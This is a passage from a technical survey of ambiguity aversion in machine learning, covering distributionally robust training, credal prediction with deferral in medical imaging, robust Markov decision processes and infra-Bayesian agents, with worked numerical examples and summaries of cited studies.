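In the hospital example, suppose the older scanner's share is equally likely to be 2% or 16%. Model A's expected loss is 0.11 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, while model B's is 0.142 and 0.158. An ambiguity-neutral developer prefers model A, because its average loss is 0.145 and model B's is 0.150. With β at 0.05, the averages of φ correspond to sure losses of 0.156 for model A and 0.150 for model B, so model B is preferred. With β at 1, model A is preferred again, because φ is nearly straight over such a small range of losses. The choice of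 β therefore has to suit the scale of the loss.

Bariletto and Ho tested their criterion in three simulations and on three real datasets. The first simulation was a regression on 200 datasets, each with 100 training examples and 90 inputs, only five of which affected the output. In the second, they estimated an average from ten genuine observations and three outliers. The third was a classification task similar to the regression. They report that their criterion gave smaller and less variable errors in all three simulations than unpenalized fitting or a neutral penalty.

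The regression settings make it hard to credit ambiguity aversion for the improvement. Bariletto and Ho multiplied the squared error by 0.001, to keep the computation stable, and set β to 1. A model whose coefficients are all zero has an average squared error of about 11, which this scaling reduces to 0.011. The slope of φ is 1 at zero loss and about 1.011 at a loss of 0.011, so a distribution under which the model did that badly received only about 1% more influence than one it fitted perfectly. Some other difference in how they fitted the models may explain the gain.

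On the real data, they repeatedly trained on small batches and tested on held-out examples. The table gives the average test loss in thousandths, with its standard deviation across batches in brackets.

| Task | Examples per batch | No penalty | LASSO-type penalty | Smooth criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 20 | 14.2 (12.7) | 0.7 (0.06) | 0.6 (0.04) |
| Wine quality | 30 | 1.4 (0.4) | 0.9 (0.08) | 0.9 (0.06) |
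| Daily drinks, from blood tests | 20 | 1.2 (0.5) | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.07) |

The smooth criterion was the steadiest method on every task and had the lowest average loss on two of them. But the comparisons left out an ambiguity-neutral version, with the same Dirichlet process but no φ, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from ambiguity aversion and how much from a different penalty. If these losses also include the factor of 0.001, a model that gave every patient a 50% chance of diabetes would have scored 0.69, so even the better methods learned little from 20 patients.

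Bariletto and colleagues extended the criterion to data from several sources. In simulations with two related groups of 100 examples, it generally did better than smooth criteria that pooled the groups or treated them separately. This gain comes from sharing data between groups, which their ambiguity-neutral criterion also does.

### Sampling error and shift

In all these experiments, the test data came from the same population or groups as the genuine training data, so the results measure protection against sampling error, the chance differences between a small sample and its source. Bariletto and Ho's guarantee that the method finds the best model in the long run also requires β to grow with the sample, which makes the method's caution fade.

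Wasserstein sets usually come with a similar condition. According to Li and colleagues, a standard result sets the radius in proportion to

*n*^(−1/max(2, *d*)),

where *n* is the number of examples and *d* the number of dimensions in the data. With 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.01 in two dimensions and about 0.4 in ten. It shrinks to zero as the sample grows, slowly if there are many dimensions. Li and colleagues observe that guarantees of this kind make the method a tool against overfitting rather than against large shifts. A million more scans from last year would tell the hospital last year's mix of scanners more exactly, but would not bring next year's mix any closer to it.

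Protection against shift needs a radius that matches the size of the shift, which the training sample can't supply. Let Δ be the Wasserstein distance between the training distribution and the one met in use, and let *L* be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the radius, Li and colleagues prove that the excess loss from ordinary training is at most

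*L* × Δ,

and that the excess loss from robust training with radius *r* is at most

*L* × max(Δ − *r*, 0) + penalty(*r*).

The penalty is how much the worst distribution in the set raises the loss of the model that is best for the training distribution. A larger radius lowers the first term and raises the second. The penalty can be as large as *L* × *r*, in which case the two bounds are equal for any radius up to Δ. The robust guarantee is better only if the penalty is smaller than *L* × *r*.

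Li and colleagues then simulated a shop that sells two products, each with an average demand of 50 units. A shortage costs 3 per unit of the first product and 5 per unit of the second, an unsold unit of either costs 1, and the shop can stock 105 units in total. With ordinary training, the shop would order about 51 units of the first product and 52 of the second, leaving little spare capacity. Robust training guards mainly against shortages of the second product, so the shop has to stock less of the first to make room for more of the second.

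When the shop knew the size of the shift but not its direction, robust training had lower losses overall than ordinary training across 500 random directions, and its advantage grew with the size of the shift. It could still do worse when demand rose mainly for the first product. In another test, where the true shift was 16 units, mostly towards the first product, the robust order stayed close to the ordinary one at small radii and got increasingly worse at radii several times too large. The right radius is therefore not enough if the real shift points in a different direction from the worst one in the set.

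The cost of excess caution also depends on prices. In a simulated network of ten shops, demand rose after training, and emergency orders cost 30 per unit. Robust training generally lowered total costs when the developer underestimated the rise. When the developer overestimated it and ordinary stock cost only 5 per unit, the robustly trained model ordered far too much stock at the start and did substantially worse than the ordinarily trained one. This disadvantage shrank as ordinary stock became more expensive, because the robustly trained model then ordered less.

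Robust satisficing avoids choosing a radius. The developer names an acceptable loss τ, and the method finds the model with the smallest *k* for which

expected loss under *p* ≤ τ + *k* × (distance of *p* from the reference)

for every *p*. In the ten-shop network, this method cost less than robust training when the developer had greatly underestimated the shift. But in the two-product test with random directions, it did worse overall than ordinary training. Choosing τ well also takes some knowledge of the shift.

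Developers often choose such settings by cross-validation, which tests each value on held-out parts of the training data. Bariletto and colleagues do this for their method. Cross-validation works for sampling error, but 5% of the hospital's held-out scans would come from the older machine, the same share as in the training data, so cross-validation would favour model A.

Robust training has a clear advantage when researchers know what will vary. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) tested a least-squares problem in which one uncertain number changed the equations. The tests widened that number's range by up to eleven times, and every robust method had a much lower loss than ordinary training. The changes in a real deployment can rarely be described by one number whose role the developer already knows.

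### The record on natural shifts

On real shifts, robust training has usually done about as well as ordinary training. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares models on a collection of prediction tasks that use tables of records. On the unemployment task, an ordinary neural network reached 96.0% accuracy on shifted data, a distributionally robust one reached 96.1%, and the group version reached 95.8%. A version that treated each label as a group reached 92.6%, and it also lost more than two points on familiar data. That version prepares for changes in how common unemployment is, but probably makes more mistakes on the more common label as a result.

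Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared 22 methods on seven shifts between places, years or age groups. They found that the results of robust methods varied greatly with how they were configured. They also examined 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87% of these, concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall.

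Standard ambiguity sets are poorly suited to this kind of shift. In one task, a model trained in California predicted from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. It was right 81.7% of the time in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, mostly because people with similar records had different chances of a high income in the two places. A divergence ball around the California data contains reweighted versions of that data. Some of these change the relation between education and income, but the worst case among them need not resemble Puerto Rico.

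Adding one variable, how well a person speaks English, raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and barely changed it in California. Liu and colleagues also found that a small amount of data from the new setting helped considerably. Both remedies add information about the shift rather than making the model more conservative.

The revised version of this study, published in *Management Science* in 2026, covers 172 pairs of settings and 45 methods. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and the care taken in tuning it mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. Robust training takes extra effort to set up, and on these shifts it did not avoid the losses it was meant to avoid. This counts against Premise 4 for data of this kind, but does not completely refute it, because worst-case training is designed to limit the loss under the worst distribution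 in its set, and a particular state or year may not be close to that worst case.

### Preference training for language models

Developers can apply the same objective when they train language models on human preferences. In direct preference optimization, people choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer and less likely to give the other. If 95% of the choices come from one group, the average loss mostly reflects that group's preferences.

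In the survey *RLHF* (2025), the group-robust version minimizes the worst weighted average of the group losses plus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The survey reports that on Open-Opinions, a fairness benchmark, this method narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% with no change in the average win rate. A method can narrow the gap by serving the best-served group less well, as with the hospital's third model, which has no gap, but the unchanged win rate makes a large loss of that sort less likely. Treating known groups equally is still a different goal from preparing for users whom nobody sampled.

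*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) doesn't need group labels. It defines the ambiguity set by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Unlike a set defined by Kullback-Leibler divergence, this set can include inputs that never occurred in training. In practice, though, the method gives higher weights to the examples in each training batch that make up the worst case, so it can't add medical questions to preference data that contain none.

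### When the worst cases are errors

Worst-case training gives the most weight to the examples with the highest losses, and some of those may be mistakes in the data. If 99 examples each have a loss of 0.1 and one mislabelled example has a loss of 5, the mislabelled example contributes about a third of the average loss. If the ambiguity set lets any example have ten times its usual weight, the mislabelled example contributes 85% of the worst-case loss, which pushes the model towards fitting the wrong label. Bariletto and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which outliers made robust training unstable and less accurate, and they propose a refinement of their method that filters out poorly fitting observations during training.

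Filtering helps if those observations are errors. But model A also fits scans from the hospital's older machine poorly, and a filter might remove the cases that robust training was supposed to protect. Loss alone doesn't distinguish errors from these scans, so the developer has to find out where the high-loss examples came from.

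## Predicting with sets of probabilities and deferring

Robust training fixes in advance how cautiously a model acts, and it does so for every input. A system can also adjust its caution case by case if its predictor, called a credal predictor, returns a set of probability distributions that is narrow where the data support one answer and wide where they don't. The system can then apply a worst-case rule to the set or defer to a person or another system. Either option is an improvement only if the sets are wide in the cases where a single estimate would have led to a serious mistake.

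### Three models and one scan

Suppose three models read the same tissue scan and give tumour probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40. Missing a tumour carries a loss of 100. A biopsy carries a loss of 20 and finds any tumour, so it is the better choice when the probability is above 0.20.

| Estimate | Tumour probability | Expected loss from clearing the patient | Loss from a biopsy | Better action |
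|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2% | 2 | 20 | clear |
| Second model | 5% | 5 | 20 | clear |
| Third model | 40% | 40 | 20 | biopsy |
| Average | 15.7% | 15.7 | 20 | clear |

An ambiguity-neutral system that weights the models equally uses the average and clears the patient. A system with a worst-case rule compares the highest expected losses, 40 for clearing and 20 for a biopsy, and orders the biopsy. A system could also defer whenever the best action differs across the distributions in the set. Here the set runs from 2% to 40%, which includes the 20% threshold, so the system passes the scan to a pathologist.

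Ordering the biopsy leads to a loss 18 higher than clearing the patient if the first model is right, and 20 lower if the third is right. A neutral system would also order the biopsy if it gave the third model more than about 45% of the weight and split the rest equally.

Neutral systems can defer too. Suppose using the pathologist's time adds a loss of 5 and the pathologist never makes a mistake, so only patients with a tumour go on to a biopsy. The expected loss from deferring is then 5 + 20*p*, where *p* is the tumour probability. At the average probability of 15.7%, this is 8.1, so the neutral system defers. It would also defer if all three models gave 15.7%. The disagreement rule would clear that patient because the models all support clearing, although about one in six such patients has a tumour. Deferring on disagreement alone is therefore worse than comparing expected losses when the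 developer knows the loss from deferring and the pathologist's accuracy, but it makes more sense when the developer doesn't know them.

### Building the set

The simplest way to build a set is to train several models and let each class's probability range from the lowest to the highest value they give. With three or more classes, this "box" can contain distributions that are not mixtures of the models' predictions. Suppose one model gives 80% to benign, 10% to inflamed and 10% to malignant tissue, and another gives 40%, 30% and 30%. Every mixture makes inflamed and malignant equally likely, but the box also contains 60%, 10% and 30%. A developer who doesn't want these extra distributions can keep only the mixtures.

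Some methods drop outlying models to stop the set from becoming too large. In the tumour example, dropping the model furthest from the average would remove the 40% estimate. The remaining range, from 2% to 5%, would support only clearing the patient, even though the discarded model may have been the only one to detect the tumour.

Ensemble members usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that disagreement among members therefore mainly reflects the randomness of training, when it should reflect uncertainty about the data the system will encounter. Their method, CreDRO, gives each member a different degree of robust training. Each member learns only from the examples with the highest losses in each batch, and the share it uses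 is fixed. With five members and batches of 128, the members learn from 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples. The last member gets ordinary training, and the first is trained for a population in which difficult cases are much more common.

Relative likelihood provides a test of which models belong in the set. It is the probability that a model gives to the training labels, divided by the probability that the best-fitting model gives them. The set keeps every model for which this ratio is at least α. For example, if a clinic has seen *n* similar patients and none had a tumour, the best-fitting tumour rate is zero, and a rate of *p* has a relative likelihood of (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate in the set is then

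1 − α^(1/*n*).

At α = 0.15, this is 21% after 8 patients and 9% after 20.

Nobody can search every possible neural network for those that pass this test, so *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single trained model. The method adds a constant, positive or negative, to the model's raw score for one class on every input, until the model's likelihood on labelled data falls to the fraction α of its original value. Raising a class's score always raises its probability, so the largest and smallest permitted constants give the ends of that class's probability range. If the model gives a tumour 5% and the permitted constants are +1 and −1, the range is 1.9% to 12.5%. With ten classes, the developer solves 20 small optimization problems without retraining the model.

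The constants are the same for every input, so an image unlike anything in the training data gets no extra width. If the model gives it a 0.01% chance of being a tumour, adding 1 to the score raises that only to 0.03%. The constants also shrink as labelled data accumulate, roughly halving when the number of similar examples quadruples. Like a Wasserstein ball that shrinks as the sample grows, these sets mostly allow for sampling error, and a later shift can fall well outside them.

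In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) make the width of the set depend on the input. Their method, CreWare, gives each training image a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close the network's internal representation of it is to that of the new image. The sum of these weights serves as *n*, the number of similar examples. Suppose α is 0.95 and all the similar examples are benign. The highest tumour probability in the set is then 0.05% if the weights add up to 100, 9.8% if they add up to 0.5, and 99% if they add up to 0.01. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether such sets can have a formal guarantee like that of conformal prediction.

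Doubt can also come from the labels. If three out of four pathologists call a scan malignant, a majority vote records the same label as a unanimous vote, and training more networks on that label can't recover the disagreement. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) would instead record every distribution that gives "malignant" a probability of at least 75%. They train one output of their network against the least favourable of these distributions and another against the most favourable. All mixtures of the two outputs form the predicted set.

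### Recognizing unfamiliar images

Researchers rarely know how wide a set should be, so they usually test credal predictors indirectly by checking whether unfamiliar images get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, which would be 50% if the scores were guesses.

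Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on five other datasets. The table shows the effect of robust training separately from the effect of using a credal set instead of mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement in an ensemble.

| Training and measure | House numbers | Scenes | CIFAR-100 photographs | Clothing | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
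| Ordinary, mutual information | 94.8% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary, credal set | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| Robust, mutual information | 95.7% | 91.1% | 91.6% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| Robust, credal set (CreDRO) | 97.4% | 92.7% | 92.5% | 96.4% | 91.1% |

On the CIFAR-100 photographs, each change alone added one percentage point, and the two together added 1.9. The average of the robust networks' predictions was also slightly more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, at 96.4% compared with 95.7%.

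Wang and colleagues also checked whether robust training would concentrate on mislabelled examples, since these tend to have high losses. With five networks and a fifth of the training labels wrong, CreDRO's score on house numbers fell from 96.6% to 88.9%, while the score of credal sets from ordinary networks fell further, from 93.8% to 83.7%. Random labelling errors did less damage than one might expect from the worst-case objective, although systematic errors could behave differently.

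Decalibration takes much less computing time to train than an ensemble but detects unfamiliar images less well. In tests by Hofman and colleagues, training one network took 36 minutes, while training an ensemble of ten took almost six hours. At α = 0.95, decalibration scored 88.5% on house numbers and 85.4% on CIFAR-100, against 95.7% and 91.6% for sets from an ordinary ensemble. Its scores were best at α = 1, where in theory the set should contain only the model's original prediction, and worse than chance at every α tested from 0.6 down. Wider sets therefore do not by themselves improve detection of unfamiliar inputs.

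All these networks learned from everyday photographs. Löhr and colleagues trained networks to classify blood cells, then tested them on other kinds of medical image.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble, credal set | CreDRO | CreWare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 77% | 76% | 91% |
| Skin lesions | 64% | 60% | 96% |
| Retinal cross-sections | 18% | 14% | 99.8% |
| Retinal photographs | 7% | 6% | 99.5% |
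| Breast ultrasound | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98% |

In more than 97% of comparisons, both ensembles were more certain about a breast ultrasound image than about a real blood cell, even though the ultrasound fit none of the blood cell types they could choose from. Their members shared the same training data and architecture, so they could all confidently choose the same wrong class. Robust training didn't prevent this, because the hardest blood cells look nothing like ultrasound images. The 255 hurricane forecasts that all missed Category 5 strength agreed for a similar reason. A worst-case rule applied to these ensembles would have been least cautious in the cases where caution mattered most.

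The ensembles also reacted too little to gradual shifts. As Löhr and colleagues corrupted the blood-cell images more severely, accuracy dropped sharply but the ensembles' sets barely widened, while CreWare's widened considerably.

CreWare's advantage is partly built in, because it measures how close an image is to the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues objected in 2025 that uncertainty about a label is different from unfamiliarity with an input, and Löhr and colleagues acknowledge the objection. A blurred cell from the usual microscope can be hard to classify even though the image is familiar. A system that defers on every unfamiliar image might send all of a new scanner's images to a pathologist, including textbook examples of tumours that are easy to classify.

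Hofman and colleagues make a related point about methods that only measure familiarity. One such method, using a single network, scored 97% on house numbers, but a system can't choose an action from that output alone. It can, however, use a range of tumour probabilities directly to calculate expected losses. CreWare produces such a range by assuming that a label is more uncertain when there are fewer similar examples. This is a reasonable default but can be wrong for a particular scanner.

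### Scoring the width of a set

To rank images by uncertainty, researchers have to reduce each set to one number, and they disagree about how. Most of the tests above used entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Consider two ranges of tumour probability, both 20 percentage points wide:

| Range | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy | Difference |
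|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 0.29 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.52 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.97 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.03 |

By this measure, the second range has almost no uncertainty about the probability, although it is as wide as the first. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, add that this measure is only the difference between two entropies and has no clear meaning of its own. An alternative, the generalized Hartley measure, reflects how many outcomes remain possible, but calculating it requires a sum over every subset of the classes, or about 10^30 subsets for 100 classes. González-García and colleagues propose a score based on the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. With two classes, this score agrees with earlier measures based on the width of the range.

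Löhr and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with average width instead of entropy, and CreWare still came first. They report this check only for CIFAR-10, so the choice of measure may explain part of the ensembles' failure on the medical images.

Width isn't the right measure for every decision either. In the tumour example, every probability from 30% to 60% supports a biopsy even though the range is wide, while the narrower range of 15% to 25% includes probabilities that support each action. A system that compares actions directly doesn't need a score, but a score is useful when pathologists can review only a limited number of scans and the scans must be ranked.

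### Effects on losses and decisions

Hofman and colleagues used their uncertainty scores with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables of data. They produced credal sets by decalibration and used them to choose which examples people should label next. Accuracy rose faster than with randomly chosen examples. But random choice is a weak baseline, and they did not compare their method with choosing examples by the uncertainty of the model's single prediction, which an ambiguity-neutral system could also do. They also applied decalibration to CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to text and would take a great deal of computation to retrain as an ensemble. They tested whether the credal sets contained the spread of labels that people gave to CIFAR-10 images, but this did not measure how well the sets support decisions.

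Löhr and colleagues combined credal sets with a rule designed to limit large losses. For each action *a*, the rule calculates

max over *q* in the set of Σ_y *q*(*y*) × max(cost(*a*, *y*) − *v*, 0),

and takes the action with the lowest value. Only the part of a cost above the threshold *v* counts. They chose *v* on held-out data to minimize the average loss over the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. If the set contains one distribution, the rule is averse to risk but neutral toward ambiguity. If *v* is below every cost, it gives the same choices as maxmin.

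They tested the rule on corrupted images of tissue and blood cells. CreWare's losses in the worst cases were equal to or lower than those of two risk-averse training methods and of ensemble sets with the same rule, and its advantage grew with the corruption. Its average loss was also lower on badly corrupted tissue images, but slightly higher on clean ones. When α was 1, which left only CreWare's single best estimate, its losses rose much more under corruption, so the sets themselves helped.

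These were log losses on predictions, though, and no treatment depended on them. A model can improve its worst log losses just by becoming vaguer. With nine types of tissue, giving each type a probability of 1/9 produces a log loss of 2.2 on every image, while giving the correct type a probability of 0.1% produces a loss of 6.9. The advantage was smaller under the Brier loss, a squared-error measure that limits the penalty for one confident mistake.

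In a separate simulation, the system chose what to do with each patient, at the following costs:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

The training data included only about 6 of 120 septic patients with unusual symptoms, so nearly everyone in training with similar symptoms was healthy. An ordinary network that minimized expected loss had an average loss of 1.63 per patient and 10.2 in the worst tenth of cases. CreWare had a higher average loss, 1.97, but reduced the loss in the worst tenth to 6.7, mainly by sending fewer septic patients home.

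The decisions changed here, but whether they improved depends on the hospital's aims. Over the 8,000 test patients, the cautious system's total loss was about 2,700 higher. Sending a septic patient home already counts as a loss of 20 in the table, so a hospital that wanted the lowest expected loss should have kept the ordinary network, even though that network had seen few unusual septic patients. The simulation supports Premise 4 only for a hospital that would accept a higher expected loss to avoid its worst outcomes, and that preference involves risk aversion as well as ambiguity aversion.

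The credal sets did reduce the average cost of this caution. When Löhr and colleagues applied the same rule to the ordinary network's single estimate, or to sets from an ensemble, the worst cases improved but the average cost roughly tripled, because the system admitted nearly everyone to intensive care. This can easily happen because intensive care never costs more than 8, so with *v* at 8 the rule treats it as having no cost and admits anyone with any chance of sepsis. CreWare also estimates probabilities from similar patients instead of using the network's output. The simulation did not test that estimate without its set, so the lower cost may be partly due to the estimate.

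Training on 30 unusual septic patients instead of 6 removed most of the difference. The ordinary network's loss in the worst tenth was 7.4, and the ensemble sets did slightly better than CreWare, at 6.36 against 6.49. With no such patients in training, a network trained to limit its worst losses did as badly as the ordinary one because it had no such losses to learn from, while CreWare's loss rose only to 6.9.

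### Handing over the decision

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing deferral. They trained networks to detect breast cancer in small image tiles of lymph-node tissue from Camelyon17, a Dutch collection. The training set had about 383,000 tiles from three hospitals that used the same make of scanner, and the test set had about 256,000 tiles from two hospitals with other makes. The researchers removed the tiles with the most uncertain predictions first and measured accuracy on the rest. CreDRO did better overall than an ordinary ensemble and an earlier credal method, CreDE. CreDE's accuracy fell as it rejected more tiles, so it tended to reject tiles it would have classified correctly.

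But nobody made a decision about the rejected tiles, so these results measure the quality of the ranking and not the benefit of deferring. Suppose a system classifies 900 out of 1,000 tiles correctly. It rejects 200 tiles, 120 of which it would have classified correctly, and classifies 780 of the remaining 800 correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining tiles is 97.5%, regardless of how well pathologists classify the rejected ones. If they classify 90% of the rejected tiles correctly, the total rises to 960. If they classify only 55% correctly, because those tiles are hard for people too, the total falls to 890, and the hospital would have done better to accept all of the system's answers.

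Deferral can work especially well when the person has information the model lacks. A new scanner's colours might impair the networks' predictions but make no difference to a pathologist, who could also rescan the tissue or order another stain. When the slide is unclear, a second opinion on the same image may add little. Some systems also have no time to wait, such as a robotaxi approaching a flooded road. Before a hospital relies on deferral, it needs to know its pathologists' accuracy on the tiles the system would send them, which could be well below their accuracy on all tiles.

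## Agents that learn and act under ambiguity

Ambiguity aversion is harder to apply to a delivery robot than to a system that reads scans, which makes one decision per patient. The robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects where it goes next and what it can learn. It therefore has to evaluate whole plans and revise its ambiguity set as evidence comes in.

### Planning against a set of models

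The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). A reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ^*t* of its face value, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The highest expected total reward from each state, *V*(*s*), solves the Bellman equation

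*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)].

This agent is ambiguity-neutral because it plans with a single *P*. A robust Markov decision process, as Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replaces *P* with a set of transition models and looks for the policy with the best worst case. (A policy is a rule that selects actions from what the agent has observed.) In the simplest version, every combination of state and action has its own ambiguity set *C*(*s*, *a*), and the equation becomes

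*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of {min over *p* in *C*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s*′) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)]}.

In *Dynamic Programming*, Sargent and Stachurski (2024) describe a similar calculation as a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the transition probabilities. They also cover a version with a penalty instead of a hard limit. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the inner minimum becomes the exponential formula of the multiplier form, so the planner needs only a reference model and a value for λ.

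A planner can solve the robust equation by guessing *V*, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so with γ at 0.9, fifty rounds reduce it to at most about half a percent of its original size. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) restates the theorem that guarantees this convergence and that the equation has only one solution.

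In the equation, the imaginary opponent chooses the worst distribution at each step independently of its choices at other steps. Sets that allow this are called rectangular. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that only rectangular sets work with step-by-step planning in every problem.

Rectangular sets can be very pessimistic. Suppose a robot's route has ten stretches, and the chance of getting stuck on each is between 1% and 5%. The robust equation uses 5% for every stretch, which gives a 60% chance of finishing. If the developer knows that at most one stretch is worse than 1%, the worst-case chance of finishing is 87%. But a set with that restriction isn't rectangular, because a high risk on one stretch rules out a high risk on the others. A robot that plans with the rectangular set may therefore reject a route that is safe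 enough.

### When new evidence reverses a plan

Updating an ambiguity set causes a separate problem, as it did for Siniscalchi's player, who couldn't commit to a plan. Suppose a player wins a prize worth 1 if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. If it isn't, the player learns this and bets on red or black for the same prize. A maxmin player plans to bet on black, because that gives a two-in-three chance of winning overall, while betting on red might give only one in three.

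If the player learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, red now has the better guarantee, so the player switches to it. This decision rule is therefore dynamically inconsistent, meaning that a plan that was best at the start may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out.

Planning with a rectangular set from the start restores consistency. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) mentions the economic research that established this connection. To make the urn's set rectangular, the player has to combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible split between red and black. One combination has 90 red balls and no others, although the player knows that only 30 are red. Under this larger set, betting on black guarantees no chance of winning, while betting on red still guarantees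 a one-in-three chance. The player plans to bet on red and does so, which is consistent but gives up the guaranteed two-in-three chance.

Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's framework, keeps the original set and changes the update. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes an agent that stores a number, the offset, with each distribution. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds the expected reward from those outcomes to the offset. It keeps the original probabilities of the remaining outcomes, without rescaling each distribution to sum to one. A bet is then worth

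offset + Σ (original probability × reward), summed over the outcomes that remain.

The table shows the two extreme distributions after the player learns that the ball isn't yellow.

| Urn | Probability left on red | Probability left on black | Offset from yellow | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 black balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

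The lowest value is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as it was before the draw, so the player keeps to the plan. The full rule then rescales the whole set together, which doesn't change the ranking of the bets. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option and the rule leads to the same choices as ordinary Bayesian updating. In simulations of four simple problems, the infra-Bayesian agent with a single distribution behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

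To stay consistent, the player must let the bet depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, even after learning that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow paid nothing, both offsets would be zero and the player would bet on red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison with the sunk-cost fallacy therefore applies to this agent too, though the bet can be defended as part of a plan with a better guarantee. In an example from the blog post *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, the update also becomes extremely sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about outcomes that earlier observations had made unlikely.

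### A bet against a predictor

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb uses a thought experiment to argue for infra-Bayesianism. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. An opponent called Omega chooses which question to ask. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the agent's bets.

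A Bayesian agent has a joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice. Suppose it assumes that its own bet affects none of these. Whichever question Omega asks, the agent then considers one of the two answers at least 50% likely, so betting on that answer seems to be worth at least

0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05.

The agent therefore always bets. But if the questions are independent, it would be right about both only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega can ask a question that the agent will get wrong. The real expected payoff is

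0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. The term is slightly too strong for a single round, since the agent still wins a quarter of the time, but over many rounds a loss is almost certain. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way Omega might choose the question. For any pair of answers, betting has a negative expected payoff under some of these ways, so the agent refuses to bet and loses nothing.

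A Bayesian doesn't have to lose, however. Suppose it gives a weight *w* to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions it will get wrong, and otherwise assumes that the choice is random. Its chance of being right is 0.5 − 0.25*w*, and betting is worth

0.05 − 0.525*w*,

which is negative once *w* exceeds about 9.5%. Gelb objects that a Bayesian can escape only by assuming an odd causal structure in which its bet influences the real answer. But the answers can stay fixed while Omega's choice of question depends on a prediction of the bet. This is how the thought experiment describes Omega, so the Bayesian only needs an accurate model of its opponent.

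Even a small initial suspicion is enough to make the Bayesian agent quit if the game continues. Each loss multiplies the odds of the hostile hypothesis by 1.5 and each win halves them, so with *w* at 1% the agent would quit after about 20 rounds on average, having lost about $9. With *w* at zero, it would never quit. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the loss without assigning a probability to Omega's hostility, but it also refuses to play when the questions are random, which gives up $0.05 a round.

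The result also depends on whether Omega can predict everything the agent does. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its answer is right half the time, whichever question it gets. Betting then has an expected payoff of $0.05 under every distribution in the set, so a maxmin agent would bet too. Refusing is right only if Omega can predict or influence the coin.

The infra-Bayesian study simulated a related puzzle, Newcomb's problem. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box always holds $1, and the agent may take both. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent chose correctly whatever the predictor's accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and that accuracy, so there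 was no ambiguity, and a Bayesian agent that compared whole policies by expected reward would have made the same choices.

### The trap bandit

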